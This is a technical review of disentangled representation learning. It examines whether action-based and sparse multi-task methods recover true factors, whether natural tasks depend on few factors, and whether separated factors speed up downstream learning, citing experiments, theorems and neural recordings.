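The ACF experiments use small worlds drawn as 32 × 32 colour images, with 150,000 transitions each. In Grid2D, an agent moves on a continuous plane. In FourRooms, the agent can also turn, so its direction is a third controllable factor. In Taxi, a taxi picks up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and takes them to a goal. In DoorKey, the agent needs a key to open a door.

Each code was scored with matched R², using neural networks instead of linear models to predict the factors. The diagonal of the table of R² values holds the matched pairs of code variables and factors, so a perfect code would score 1 there and close to 0 elsewhere.

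Some factors naturally move together. A passenger in the taxi has the same position as the taxi, so a latent dimension that stores only the taxi's position also predicts the passenger's. To allow for this, the paper corrects each score:

corrected R² = max(R² − b, 0) / (1 − b),

where b is the R² from predicting the factor using all the other true factors. If b is 0.4, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and a perfect score stays at 1. The correction also hides some real mixing, because any raw score below b becomes zero, whatever caused it.

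The table gives the corrected scores, averaged over five random seeds. GCL is the contrastive method from *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*. The Markov baseline learns to predict actions and their effects but is not designed to separate factors.

| World | ACF, diagonal | GCL, diagonal | Mechanism sparsity, diagonal | Markov, diagonal | ACF, largest off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
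| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.632 | 0.521 | 0.000 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.348 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.220 | 0.128 | 0.709 |

ACF has the highest diagonal score in every world, but its advantage is large only in FourRooms. In the other three, its 95% confidence interval overlaps with GCL's. FourRooms is difficult because moving forward changes x when the agent faces east and y when it faces north. ACF allows the variable an action affects to depend on the state, whereas the mechanism-sparsity model uses one fixed graph and had difficulty converging.

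ACF did not fully separate the factors in DoorKey. Its largest off-diagonal value was 0.709, so some latent dimension carried a lot of information about a factor matched to a different dimension. GCL's largest was 0.457.

Small differences between the scores deserve little weight. The paper reports a score for ACF in FourRooms of 0.72 before correction and 0.792 after, although the correction cannot raise a positive score. The two figures probably come from different training runs or test samples.

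Another experiment in DoorKey removed one loss at a time. Without the ratio loss, the diagonal score fell only from 0.57 to 0.51, and the ranges overlapped. Without the forward loss, it fell to 0.20. Giving the Markov baseline a separate energy for each latent dimension raised its score from 0.16 to 0.49. In DoorKey, the factored form of the model seems to have contributed more than the comparison with doing nothing.

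The paper also reports modularity and compactness, but swaps Ridgeway and Mozer's definitions. It uses "compactness" for how few factors each latent dimension encodes, and "modularity" for how few latent dimensions encode each factor. If the numbers follow those definitions, ACF's "modularity" of 0.62 and "compactness" of 0.49 in Taxi are a compactness of 0.62 and a modularity of 0.49 in the usual terms.

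### Planning with the learned code

For the planning test in Taxi, the researchers froze each encoder and trained new models to predict the next code and the reward. One kind of model used the whole code for every prediction. The other first learned which latent dimensions depended on which, then predicted each one using only the dimensions it depended on. Two simple planners searched for action sequences with high predicted reward.

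An expert code made from the known factors earned the most reward with both planners, and ACF's code came second. Models that searched for dependencies between latent dimensions also worked much better with ACF's code than with the other learned codes.

GCL's code gave slightly lower prediction errors than ACF's but led to worse plans. The paper suggests that GCL may have lost information the task needed. This is plausible, because leaving information out can make a code easier to predict. If the code omitted the passenger, for instance, a model would not have to predict where the passenger goes.

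The ranking suggests that recovering the factors helps with planning, at least in Taxi. It is weaker evidence that natural tasks depend on controllable factors, because the task is to move a taxi and a passenger, and the agent can move both. The codes also differed in how much information they held, and the test did not include a deliberately mixed copy of the expert code.

In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent benefit. Their method separates the agent's movement from that of other objects, but does not separate individual factors such as x and y. They combined four agent paths with four paths for the other objects in each simulated scene, so that training could compare images in which only one of the two differed. Training also used labels for states and movements.

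The method improved separation in all three environments that Shi and colleagues tested. In MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey, adding the separated parts to the full code raised planning success from 78.8% to 82.4%. In a driving simulator, the same addition made no difference with the researchers' own planner, but it cut success from 78.7% to 47.1% with beam search, a standard planner. They conclude that the value of the factors depends on the task and on how the planner uses them.

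### Delays, hidden objects and doors

ACF needs an action that does nothing, or an equivalent, as its reference. If it compared pushing right with pushing up, the ratio would depend on both x and y. Some systems have no natural way to do nothing. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which makes a similar comparison, uses a different reference action in some tests, such as a mirrored command to a robot's joints.

The effect must also appear in the next image. Turning up a heater changes almost nothing at first, so the ratio is close to 1 for every outcome and the classifier has little to learn from. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) labels delayed effects by recording, for each action, the context, the variable that the action affects directly and the number of steps before that variable responds. An evaluator who knows the system's equations supplies these labels, so they could help to score a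 learner but do not give it a way to find the variable.

Hidden objects violate the assumption that each image determines the state. The Taxi images avoid this problem with a striped border that marks when the passenger is aboard. As Liu and colleagues removed more of the observed numbers in their simulations, A-JEPA's matched correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

Doors and walls, which already posed a problem for selectivity, also expose the most serious limit for the conjecture. In DoorKey, the door's position varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one, so comparing actions with doing nothing gives no information about it. The 2025 version of *From Pixels to Factors* reports that ACF did not identify the door's vertical coordinate. Mechanism sparsity partly recovered the door's position, despite its lower overall score, because it also uses dependencies between factors.

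The researchers reply that the code needs to contain the door's position but does not need to separate it. This is reasonable for a planner that reads the whole code, but it means giving up the idea that the controllable features are the ones that tasks need. *From Pixels to Factors* acknowledged in 2025 that some relevant variables may not be controllable in one step, or at all. *CausalDreamer* reserves a quarter of its code for information that affects the reward but that the agent cannot control.

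## Do natural tasks depend on few factors?

The door in DoorKey matters to the task although the agent cannot move it, so a list of the factors an agent controls isn't enough to identify the factors a task depends on. The conjecture is that each natural task depends on only some of the factors, whether or not the agent controls them. Someone could define a task that depends on every factor, so the conjecture can only be about the tasks that people, animals and deployed systems actually face.

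### Rotated tasks

Suppose x and y are both 0 at the centre of the image. The coloured square is in the right half if x > 0. Checking this takes one number from the code (x, y) but both from (x + y, x − y). The square is above the diagonal from top left to bottom right if x + y > 0, and checking this takes both numbers from the first code but only one from the second.

Every task has a partner of this kind, so neither code has an advantage over all possible tasks. Replacing x with x + y in a rule that uses only x gives a rule that uses only one number of the mixed code, and the swap also works in reverse.

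Most possible tasks are not simple in either code. A yes-or-no task assigns an answer to each of the wrapping grid's 216 states, so there are 2²¹⁶ possible tasks, or about 10⁶⁵. Only about 206 billion of them depend on two or fewer of x, y and c, so a task picked at random would almost certainly depend on all three.

### What makes a task natural

We can test whether a task is natural by asking whether someone or something faces it for reasons unrelated to a list of factors. This is more useful than calling a task natural because it depends on few factors, which would be circular.

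Such tasks might still be simple, because consequences often depend on only some of a thing's properties. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, give the example of berries that differ in shape and colour. Berries of similar shape may have a similar texture whatever their colour, while red berries may taste more like one another than like blue ones. An animal predicting texture and taste would then face two tasks that each depend on one factor.

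Other everyday tasks combine factors. Johnston and Fusi also mention avocados, whose ripeness a shopper judges by both firmness and appearance. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) describes an animal that chooses between options by how much food and water they offer. The choice depends on both amounts, weighted by the animal's needs, so water counts for more when the animal is thirsty. Many airlines limit the sum of a suitcase's length, width and height, so checking whether a suitcase is allowed requires all three unless the representation stores the sum.

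These cases are consistent with the claim, since three factors out of fifty would still be few. But they show that the answer depends heavily on which factors are listed and which tasks are chosen, and researchers haven't agreed on either for real scenes.

### Two weights or four

If natural tasks depend on few factors, a learner could use the tasks to find those factors. Suppose the learner has two tasks, "report x" and "report y", and predicts each answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation.

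| Code | Weights for "report x" | Weights for "report y" | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| (x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | 4 |

Both codes give exact answers, but the axes rotated by 45 degrees need twice as many non-zero weights as x and y. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights therefore favours x and y. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, also favours them, because that sum is 2 for x and y and 2.83 for the rotated axes.

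*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* proves that, without the penalty, the best-fitting linear predictor makes the same predictions from either code, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer x and y.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the tasks required reporting the two diagonal coordinates, the rotated code would need two weights and (x, y) would need four. With all four tasks, each code needs six weights, and the penalty no longer favours either.

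### A theorem for sparse tasks

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* turns this example into a theorem. Each task has its own weights on a shared set of true features, and the features with non-zero weights are the task's support. The learner, which has one encoder and a linear predictor for each task, must fit the labels as well as possible, and no predictor may use more features than the true task does. Every best solution then recovers the true features up to order and scale, under these conditions:

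1. The learner has infinitely many tasks, and its encoder is continuous.
2. The distribution of labels determines the weighted sums behind them.
3. The features vary enough that none is always a fixed linear combination of the others, and the tasks' weights vary in at least as many directions as there are features.
4. Tasks with the same support weight its features in sufficiently varied ways.
5. For each feature, the tasks that ignore it use all the other features between them.

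The second and third conditions are enough to determine the features up to a linear mixture. The last two make it possible to undo the mixture.

The fourth condition would fail if every task that used x and y used them only through their sum, x + y, because a single latent dimension could then store the sum and serve all those tasks. The fifth condition holds if some tasks use x and y, others y and c, and others x and c, because the tasks that ignore any one factor use both of the others. It fails if every task uses either x and y or only c, since no task then uses y without x. The paper conjectures that in that case some groups of factors would stay mixed while others separated. The condition also fails if every task uses every factor.

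Unlike many of the theorems about passive data, this one doesn't require independent factors. The paper tested the method on Shapes3D, with labels calculated from the recorded factors using random sparse weights. The method recovered the factors even when they were strongly correlated, while a comparison method based on linear ICA did much worse.

The theorem requires the learner to know how many features each task uses, or at least the average. The practical version uses a penalty instead, and its strength is difficult to choose because whether the factors are separate can't be judged from accuracy on new data.

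*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) also assumes that a task may need only some of the variables in each state, and studies when a learner can recover those variables without mixing in variables from other tasks.

### Sparse predictors on real images

*Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) adds a second penalty to discourage duplicate features. Suppose a code stores x twice and two tasks need x. Each task uses one weight whether they share a copy or use different ones, so a penalty on weights is the same either way. The new penalty is the entropy of the features' shares of the total weight, which is lower when the tasks share a copy.

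They prove that sparse tasks without duplicate features can identify independent factors, even if the number of factors is unknown. They then trained networks on tasks such as deciding whether an image contains a big object on the left, with and without the penalties:

| Dataset | DCI score without penalties | DCI score with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
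| dSprites | 16.6 | 69.9 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Shapes3D | 44.4 | 87.7 | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| SmallNORB | 16.5 | 55.8 | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Cars3D | 60.5 | 92.3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Networks without the penalties solved the tasks about equally well, but their codes were much more mixed, so sparse tasks don't separate factors by themselves. In another dSprites test, with six latent dimensions for three factors, the score rose from 27.8 out of 100 with no penalty to 71.9 with the weight penalty and 98.8 with both penalties.

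Fumero and colleagues also tried six benchmarks made from photographs, artwork, medical images and text. These tasks include naming objects and telling waterbirds from landbirds, which people care about for reasons unrelated to disentanglement. Average accuracy under changed conditions rose from 81.3% to 90.5% on the bird images, and by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points on three sets of object images, two of which include artwork.

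This mildly supports the claim, since predictors that had to be sparse still did well on tasks that resemble natural ones. But higher accuracy doesn't show how many factors a task depends on, and penalties can improve accuracy just by reducing overfitting. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure disentanglement directly on real data, that such data may not have a single list of true factors, and that the data probably violate their theorem's assumptions.

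### Directions without axes

Johnston and Fusi tested whether doing many tasks could separate factors without any such penalty. They used one network to scramble five variables into a high-dimensional code in which only about 4% of units were active at a time. A second network learned several yes-or-no tasks from this code. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a flat boundary at a random angle, so a typical task depended on all five.

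The result was tested by training a linear model on one half of the space and evaluating it on the other. With eight training tasks, a classifier for a new task was more than 90% accurate in the held-out half. With nine, a linear model predicted the value of a variable there with an R² above 0.8. When each task applied to only part of the space, the network needed 14 tasks to exceed both thresholds.

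The method works because the tasks' answers are related. Fifteen flat boundaries in a space of five variables give 15 answers, but those answers mostly vary in about five dimensions. The network can produce them all most easily by strengthening a five-dimensional component of its code, which then contains the variables in roughly linear form.

It does not, however, give each variable its own unit. If the five Gaussian variables have equal variance and every boundary angle is equally likely, rotating the variables changes neither the data nor the mix of tasks, so the tasks provide no basis for preferring the original axes to rotated ones. Johnston and Fusi recover a direction for each variable, meaning that a weighted sum of units tracks it. They count this as an advantage because real neurons often respond to mixtures of variables. Like the rotated code, such a code can score close to 0 for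 DCI disentanglement.

### How noise reveals position

Vafidis and colleagues give conditions under which the variables must appear in the code. In their setup, a fixed random network scrambles a series of noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates. The agent receives the scrambled observations and must report which side of each of several boundaries the point is on.

The theorem concerns an ideal agent that outputs the correct probability for every boundary. If there is noise and the boundaries face in enough directions to cover all D dimensions, which takes at least D tasks, the agent's internal state must contain its best estimate of the hidden point. If the output units also have the usual S-shaped response, a linear model can recover that estimate almost exactly. With many more tasks than dimensions and randomly placed boundaries, the directions for different coordinates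 also become perpendicular.

The proof converts confidence into distance. If the boundary is c·x = b, where c has length 1, the estimate μ satisfies

c·μ − b = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Y),

where σ is the noise in one observation, t is the number of observations, Y is the reported probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. Suppose σ is 0.2 and there are 16 observations, so σ/√t is 0.05. The two tasks ask whether x and y are above 0. If the agent reports probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, then Φ⁻¹ gives about 1 and −1, and the estimate is (0.05, −0.05). Without noise, the ideal answers would be 1 and 0, which reveal only that x is positive and y is negative.

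Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks about a point with two coordinates. They then fitted a linear model on three quadrants and tested it on the fourth, where it recovered the coordinates with a median R² of 0.96. When they varied the number of coordinates, results were poor with fewer tasks than coordinates and improved once there were at least as many. Transformers did well almost as soon as the number of tasks equaled the number of coordinates. With extra noise during training, networks learned as much from about three tasks as they otherwise did from twelve.

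This guarantee requires noise, but networks can succeed without it, as Johnston and Fusi's did. Individual units in Vafidis and colleagues' networks also responded to mixtures of the coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues call a code disentangled when the directions for its factors are perpendicular, which is weaker than the usual requirement of one latent dimension per factor.

A winner-take-all bottleneck restricts a network by grouping units and keeping only the most active one in each group. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves that, with this bottleneck, learning many tasks can recover categorical factors, such as shape, instead of linear mixtures of them.

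### Tasks made from the answer key

In the experiments with known factors, researchers chose the factors first and then wrote each task to depend on only a few of them. Recovering those factors shows that tasks can contain enough information to reveal what they depend on. It isn't evidence that natural tasks depend on few factors, because the researchers built that property into the tasks. If they had written sparse tasks in terms of x + y and x − y, the same methods would have recovered x + y and x − y instead of x and y.

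Johnston and Fusi tested tasks whose categories don't follow the factors. They divided the space of five variables into a grid and assigned each cell to one of two categories at random. If each variable is divided in two, the grid has 32 cells. Networks trained on these tasks did not recover the variables. The counting argument would suggest this result, because one random grid task has little in common with another.

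They also mixed the two kinds of task. With 15 flat-boundary tasks and more than 45 grid tasks, the network still represented the variables in a strongly linear form. This weakens the circularity objection somewhat, since not all natural tasks have to follow the factors. Enough of them still have to, however, and the 15 flat-boundary tasks here were three times the number of variables.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* comes closest to counting how many factors a task depends on when the task wasn't made from factors. The paper trained sparse predictors on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into everyday categories, and tested them on new classification tasks. Accuracy was about the same as without the sparsity penalty until sparsity reached around 30%, and then it began to fall. If sparsity here means the share of features with zero weight, each task still used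 about 70% of the features at that point, which is more than a few. The features were also about 16,000 numbers from a trained network, not a short list of factors.

A stronger test would train an encoder on one set of natural tasks, then fit sparse predictors for new tasks using both the learned representation and randomly rotated copies of it. If natural tasks align with certain axes, predictors using the original representation should need fewer weights to reach the same accuracy than those using the rotated copies. Researchers would still have to check whether those axes match recognisable factors.

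Laboratory experiments on animals have a similar problem, because the experimenter chooses the stimulus properties and the tasks. Johnston and Fusi predict that an animal trained on several tasks that use three of five stimulus properties will represent those three in linear form, but not the other two. This is a useful test of the mechanism, but even a clear success would not show which properties matter in the wild.

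### Neurons that respond to faces

Nobody trains an animal's visual system on a list of factors, so neural recordings partly avoid the circularity. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of two macaques' brains, made while the monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers trained β-VAEs without labels on mirror images of the same photographs, then compared the models' latent dimensions with the neurons' responses.

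A lasso regression predicted each neuron's activity from a model's latent dimensions, and the model scored higher when one dimension got most of the weight. The score works much like DCI completeness, with neurons in place of factors. The β-VAEs scored higher than every other model, including ordinary autoencoders, ICA and a largely hand-built model of faces. Their latent dimensions predicted the activity of the whole population about as well as similarly small subsets of the neurons did. Among 400 β-VAEs, those that separated factors better by a label-free measure also matched single neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

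To check whether the neurons' own axes mattered, Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a weighted average of all 159. The scores fell sharply. But all the weights were positive, so the artificial neurons probably resembled the population average and one another, and this loss of variety could explain part of the drop. Rotating the responses would be a cleaner control because it preserves the distances between them.

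*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that Khosla and colleagues (2026) used randomly rotated axes as a control. They found that the original axes of sensory brain areas, and of vision and hearing networks, matched across systems more closely than the rotated ones. In language models, the paper found that individual axes carried some shared information, but that the original axes matched less closely than those produced by the best rotation.

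These results make it less likely that the brain's axes are arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the constraints of a task can produce particular axes. That would connect the axes to tasks, as the conjecture requires, but two systems can share an axis that doesn't correspond to any single factor a person would list.

The face study is better evidence about how neurons encode faces than about what natural tasks depend on. The monkeys watched passively and got juice for keeping their eyes on the screen, so the recordings can't show which facial properties their natural tasks depend on. The match between neurons and β-VAE dimensions was also incomplete. A single β-VAE dimension explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the hand-built model in only about 10% of neurons. When 300 people chose labels for the 11 dimensions of one β-VAE,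 an average of 32% agreed on the same label, compared with 12% by chance. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that so few dimensions can't fully describe faces.

In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that most dimensions of a similar model were interpretable and that the model predicted human brain scans well. But each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so this result can't show that single neurons encode single factors.

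Other recordings suggest that face neurons don't have one fixed meaning. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* found no correlation between the features that the same neurons responded to in faces and in other objects. The neurons first responded to a face along the axis they used for objects, which helps to detect a face. About 100 milliseconds after the face appeared, they switched to more varied axes suited to telling faces apart. The average firing rates that Higgins and colleagues used would blur such a switch. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that these neurons respond largely to local features, such as contrast and shape, that people may not find easy to interpret.

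Detecting a face and identifying it are different problems, so the switch fits the idea that tasks shape a code better than the idea that a brain separates the factors once and reuses the same axes for every task.

### Do different learners find the same summaries?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a related idea. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against it, describes it as the claim that many kinds of learner will settle on similar low-dimensional summaries of what matters for prediction. This differs from the claim that natural tasks depend on few factors. Learners could agree on a summary that mixes the factors, and even if each task depended on only a few factors, different learners could store them in different ways.

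*Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives one argument for agreement, which is that most details have no predictable effect far away. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to track where the cat is going but not how each of its hairs moves, and the same is true of most other animals near the cat. Wentworth suggests that natural summaries contain information that is repeated in many parts of a system. For example, you can tell how fast a whole gear is turning from the atoms in any small patch of it.

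The gear example also raises the problem of rotated axes again. We can infer the gear's speed and temperature from many different patches, but we can infer any weighted sum of the two equally well, so repetition across patches doesn't by itself favor speed and temperature over their mixtures. Erik and colleagues explain that the hypothesis therefore needs a further claim, that learners use a roughly discrete set of summaries, such as speed and temperature, rather than the endless range of mixtures between them.

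*Natural Latents* (2025) gives exact conditions under which one learner can translate another's summary. Roughly, the summary must account for how parts of the world depend on one another, and each part must reveal the summary. The conditions concern the information in the summary, and reversible changes, such as replacing speed and temperature with their sum and difference, preserve that information. The conditions can therefore guarantee translation without determining which axes either learner uses.

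The main criticism is that the usefulness of a summary depends on the observer. Learners with different bodies, instruments or goals may need to predict different things, and so may need summaries that leave out different details. Agreement among current networks is weak evidence against this, because they learn from photographs and text that people produced. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that networks represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, so two systems can look very similar while sharing only some of their features. The evidence for agreement is also mixed. Erik and colleagues cite image networks that developed similar internal parts, but also networks that learned different representations of a mathematical task despite having the same design and order of training data.

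Vafidis and colleagues suggest that networks converge on similar representations because they learn similar and sufficiently varied tasks. If so, representations should be most alike among learners that face the same tasks, and a creature with very different needs could reasonably divide the world into different factors.

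## Do separated factors speed up learning?

Even if natural tasks depend on few factors, storing those factors separately is worthwhile only if it helps a learner. The usual claim is that it improves sample efficiency. In 2019, one large study found no such benefit, while another by some of the same researchers found a clear one. A 2024 study traced most of that benefit to how easily the factors could be read from the codes, whether or not each factor had its own dimension.

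### A hundred labels or ten thousand

Locatello and colleagues tested the claim on the 12,600 VAEs from their study of passive data. The downstream task was to predict the value of each recorded factor from the code. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. For each encoder they then calculated

efficiency = (average accuracy with 100 labelled images) / (average accuracy with 10,000).

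A ratio close to 1 means that 100 labels were nearly enough. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios, even though separation had a good chance of helping trees, which need extra splits when a code mixes factors.

Accuracy itself was more closely related to the scores. On dSprites and its variants, encoders that scored higher on any measure except Modularity tended to give more accurate predictions. This relationship held to some extent on Shapes3D but was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether separation made the predictions more accurate or whether some of the scores partly measured how much information the codes held.

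They also urged caution in interpreting the negative result. Their encoders did not reliably separate factors, so encoders trained with some labels might lead to a different result. The experiment did not test for other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

The ratio can also be higher for a worse code. Suppose one code gives 45% accuracy with 100 labels and 50% with 10,000, while another gives 72% and 90%. The first code has the higher ratio, 0.90 against 0.80, although the second is more accurate at both sample sizes. A code of all zeros would score about 1, because its accuracy would stay at the level of guessing however many labels were used.

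### Puzzles with a missing panel

Predicting one factor at a time is a simple task. For something harder, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, turned to puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of three rows and three columns with the bottom-right panel missing, and the learner must pick the missing panel from six candidates. The researchers generated the puzzles from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites in five steps:

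1. Choose one, two or three factors to stay constant along each row.
2. Choose values for those factors in each row. Different rows can have different values.
3. Fill in the other factors at random, redrawing any that happen to stay constant along the first two rows.
4. Draw the nine images and remove the last one, which is the correct answer.
5. Make five wrong answers by changing factor values in the correct panel until it no longer fits the rule.

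For example, the first row might show spheres on red floors and the second cubes on blue floors, with wall colour and object size varying. If the third row starts with two cylinders on green floors, the answer is the candidate with a cylinder on a green floor.

A separated code could make the rule easier to find. If x stays constant along a row of coloured squares while y varies, the first number in the code (x, y, c) also stays constant. In the code (x + y, x − y, c), the first two numbers both vary, and only their sum stays constant.

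Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders, using six VAE methods with six penalty strengths and five random seeds on each of the two datasets. They then trained ten reasoning models on each encoder's codes, 3,600 in all. Each reasoning model was a Wild Relation Network (WReN), which scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. To score a candidate, it applies one small network to every pair of panels, adds up the results and uses a second network to turn the total into a score.

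Every training step used 32 new puzzles, so more steps also meant more examples. Van Steenkiste and colleagues compared the encoders' disentanglement scores with puzzle accuracy using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Up to about 20,000 steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy, DCI disentanglement somewhat less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By 100,000 steps, none of the scores correlated strongly with accuracy. They suggest that a neural network can overcome the difficulty of using a mixed code if it has enough examples.

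"Few examples" is relative here, since 20,000 steps use 640,000 puzzles. The test measures how quickly a network learns from a very large supply of examples, which is different from learning from a hundred labelled images.

The researchers thought the early benefit came from how the codes arranged information, because most of the VAEs reconstructed their images well. Reconstruction error also predicted accuracy early in training much less well than the FactorVAE score did. Among the better half of the reasoning models, a lower reconstruction error made little difference to early accuracy, while the FactorVAE score still correlated strongly with it.

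Reconstruction error is a poor measure of how useful a representation is for solving puzzles. Confusing a small square with a small ellipse barely affects the error because few pixels change, but it can make a puzzle about shape unsolvable. A decoder may also recover a factor that a simpler network could not easily extract. Van Steenkiste and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, that disentanglement scores might correlate with performance because they partly capture explicitness, which is how easily the factors can be read from the representation.

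The reasoning models did well after only a few steps when given the true factor values. This doesn't settle whether separation speeds up learning either, because the true factors are perfectly separated and also contain everything the puzzle depends on.

Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D experiment with Ada-GVAE, their method for learning from pairs of images. Encoders with lower reconstruction error on the pairs gave better puzzle accuracy, but again only early in training. A low error can mean the code holds more information, so this result is ambiguous in the same way.

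### Codes from a different kind of encoder

All these encoders were VAEs. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) also tested BYOL, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image. BYOL's training objective does not encourage one factor per dimension. They trained 360 VAEs and 360 BYOL encoders, then ten reasoning models on each encoder, 7,200 in all. Half the reasoning models were WReNs and half were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Training lasted 10,000 steps, within the period in which van Steenkiste and colleagues had found a benefit.

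The table shows the best encoder of each kind, with accuracies averaged over five reasoning models. Abstract dSprites is the modified version of dSprites used in the earlier study. MED is a disentanglement score suited to codes of different sizes, and it ranked the VAEs in almost exactly the same order as DCI disentanglement.

| Images | Reasoning model | Accuracy, best VAE | Accuracy, best BYOL | MED, VAE | MED, BYOL |
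|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Abstract dSprites | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Abstract dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

BYOL did better in every row despite much lower disentanglement. The Shapes3D differences are small compared with the variation among reasoning models, with a standard deviation of up to 6.4 percentage points. The gap of almost 12 points on Abstract dSprites with transformers is less likely to be due to that variation.

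BYOL also learned at least as fast as the VAEs. With WReNs on Shapes3D, BYOL was more accurate at first, the VAEs caught up, and BYOL finished slightly ahead. With transformers, BYOL's accuracy rose faster, and the two kinds of encoder ended with similar accuracy.

These comparisons show that a learner can do well on the puzzles without separated factors. Separation could still help, because BYOL differs from a VAE in many other ways, and any of those differences could make up for a mixed code.

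### Matching codes on informativeness

Nai and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of puzzle accuracy. They measured informativeness as the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicted the factors from the whole code. The table gives rank correlations with WReN accuracy on Shapes3D.

| Measure of the code | VAEs, 1,000 steps | VAEs, 10,000 steps | BYOL, 1,000 steps | BYOL, 10,000 steps |
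|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression accuracy | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| FactorVAE | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| MED | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

Informativeness predicted accuracy for both VAE and BYOL encoders, while the disentanglement scores predicted it only for VAEs. The BYOL codes varied little on some disentanglement scores, and the differences among them may have reflected other effects of training, so the negative correlations for BYOL probably don't mean that separation lowered accuracy.

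Even among the VAEs, the FactorVAE score could have correlated with accuracy only because it correlated with informativeness. To check, Nai and colleagues compared each code with the five codes closest to it in logistic regression accuracy:

adjusted score = score − average score of the five nearest codes.

If a code has a FactorVAE score of 0.90 and its five neighbours average 0.80, its adjusted score is 0.10. A positive score means the code is more disentangled than others of similar informativeness.

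After this adjustment, the correlation between the FactorVAE score and WReN accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.26 at 1,000 steps, and from 0.57 to 0.10 at 10,000. The correlation for adjusted DCI disentanglement was 0.19 at 1,000 steps, 0.08 at 2,000 and −0.08 at 10,000. Nai and colleagues conclude that separation gives a small benefit in roughly the first 2,000 steps, or 64,000 puzzles, and little after that.

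This method probably understates the benefit somewhat, because it adjusts the disentanglement score for informativeness but not the puzzle accuracy. For ordinary linear correlations, if informativeness correlates with accuracy at r, a score uncorrelated with informativeness can correlate with accuracy at no more than √(1 − r²). For the VAEs, this ceiling is roughly 0.82 at 1,000 steps and 0.51 at 10,000. As fractions of those ceilings, the adjusted FactorVAE correlations are about 0.32 and 0.20. The benefit is still modest, but it shrinks less than the unadjusted figures suggest.

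The matching is also approximate. Two codes can have the same average accuracy even if one has lost object size and the other wall colour, and they would then fail on different puzzles.

### Why the studies seemed to disagree

The three studies differed in their tasks and in what they held constant:

| Study | Task | Held constant or allowed for | Could still vary with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
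| Locatello and colleagues | Predict each factor | Encoder design and code length; the ratio partly allows for final accuracy | Information in the code and ease of reading it |
| van Steenkiste and colleagues | Matrix puzzles | The set of ten reasoning-model settings | Information in the code and ease of reading it |
| Nai and colleagues | Matrix puzzles | Reasoning-model settings and, in the matched analysis, average logistic regression accuracy | Which factors the code had lost |

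The two 2019 results are compatible. In both studies, VAEs with higher disentanglement scores tended to give better accuracy, at least on some datasets. Locatello and colleagues no longer found a reliable advantage after dividing by accuracy with 10,000 labels, which removes part of the effect of informativeness. Van Steenkiste and colleagues compared accuracies directly, so that effect remained.

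Good training can improve a VAE's separation and informativeness at the same time. Suppose some VAEs fail to store shape. Their FactorVAE scores fall because no latent dimension stays constant when shape is held fixed, and their puzzle accuracy falls because many rules involve shape. Ranking them alongside VAEs that do store shape would make separation look useful even if it contributed nothing to accuracy.

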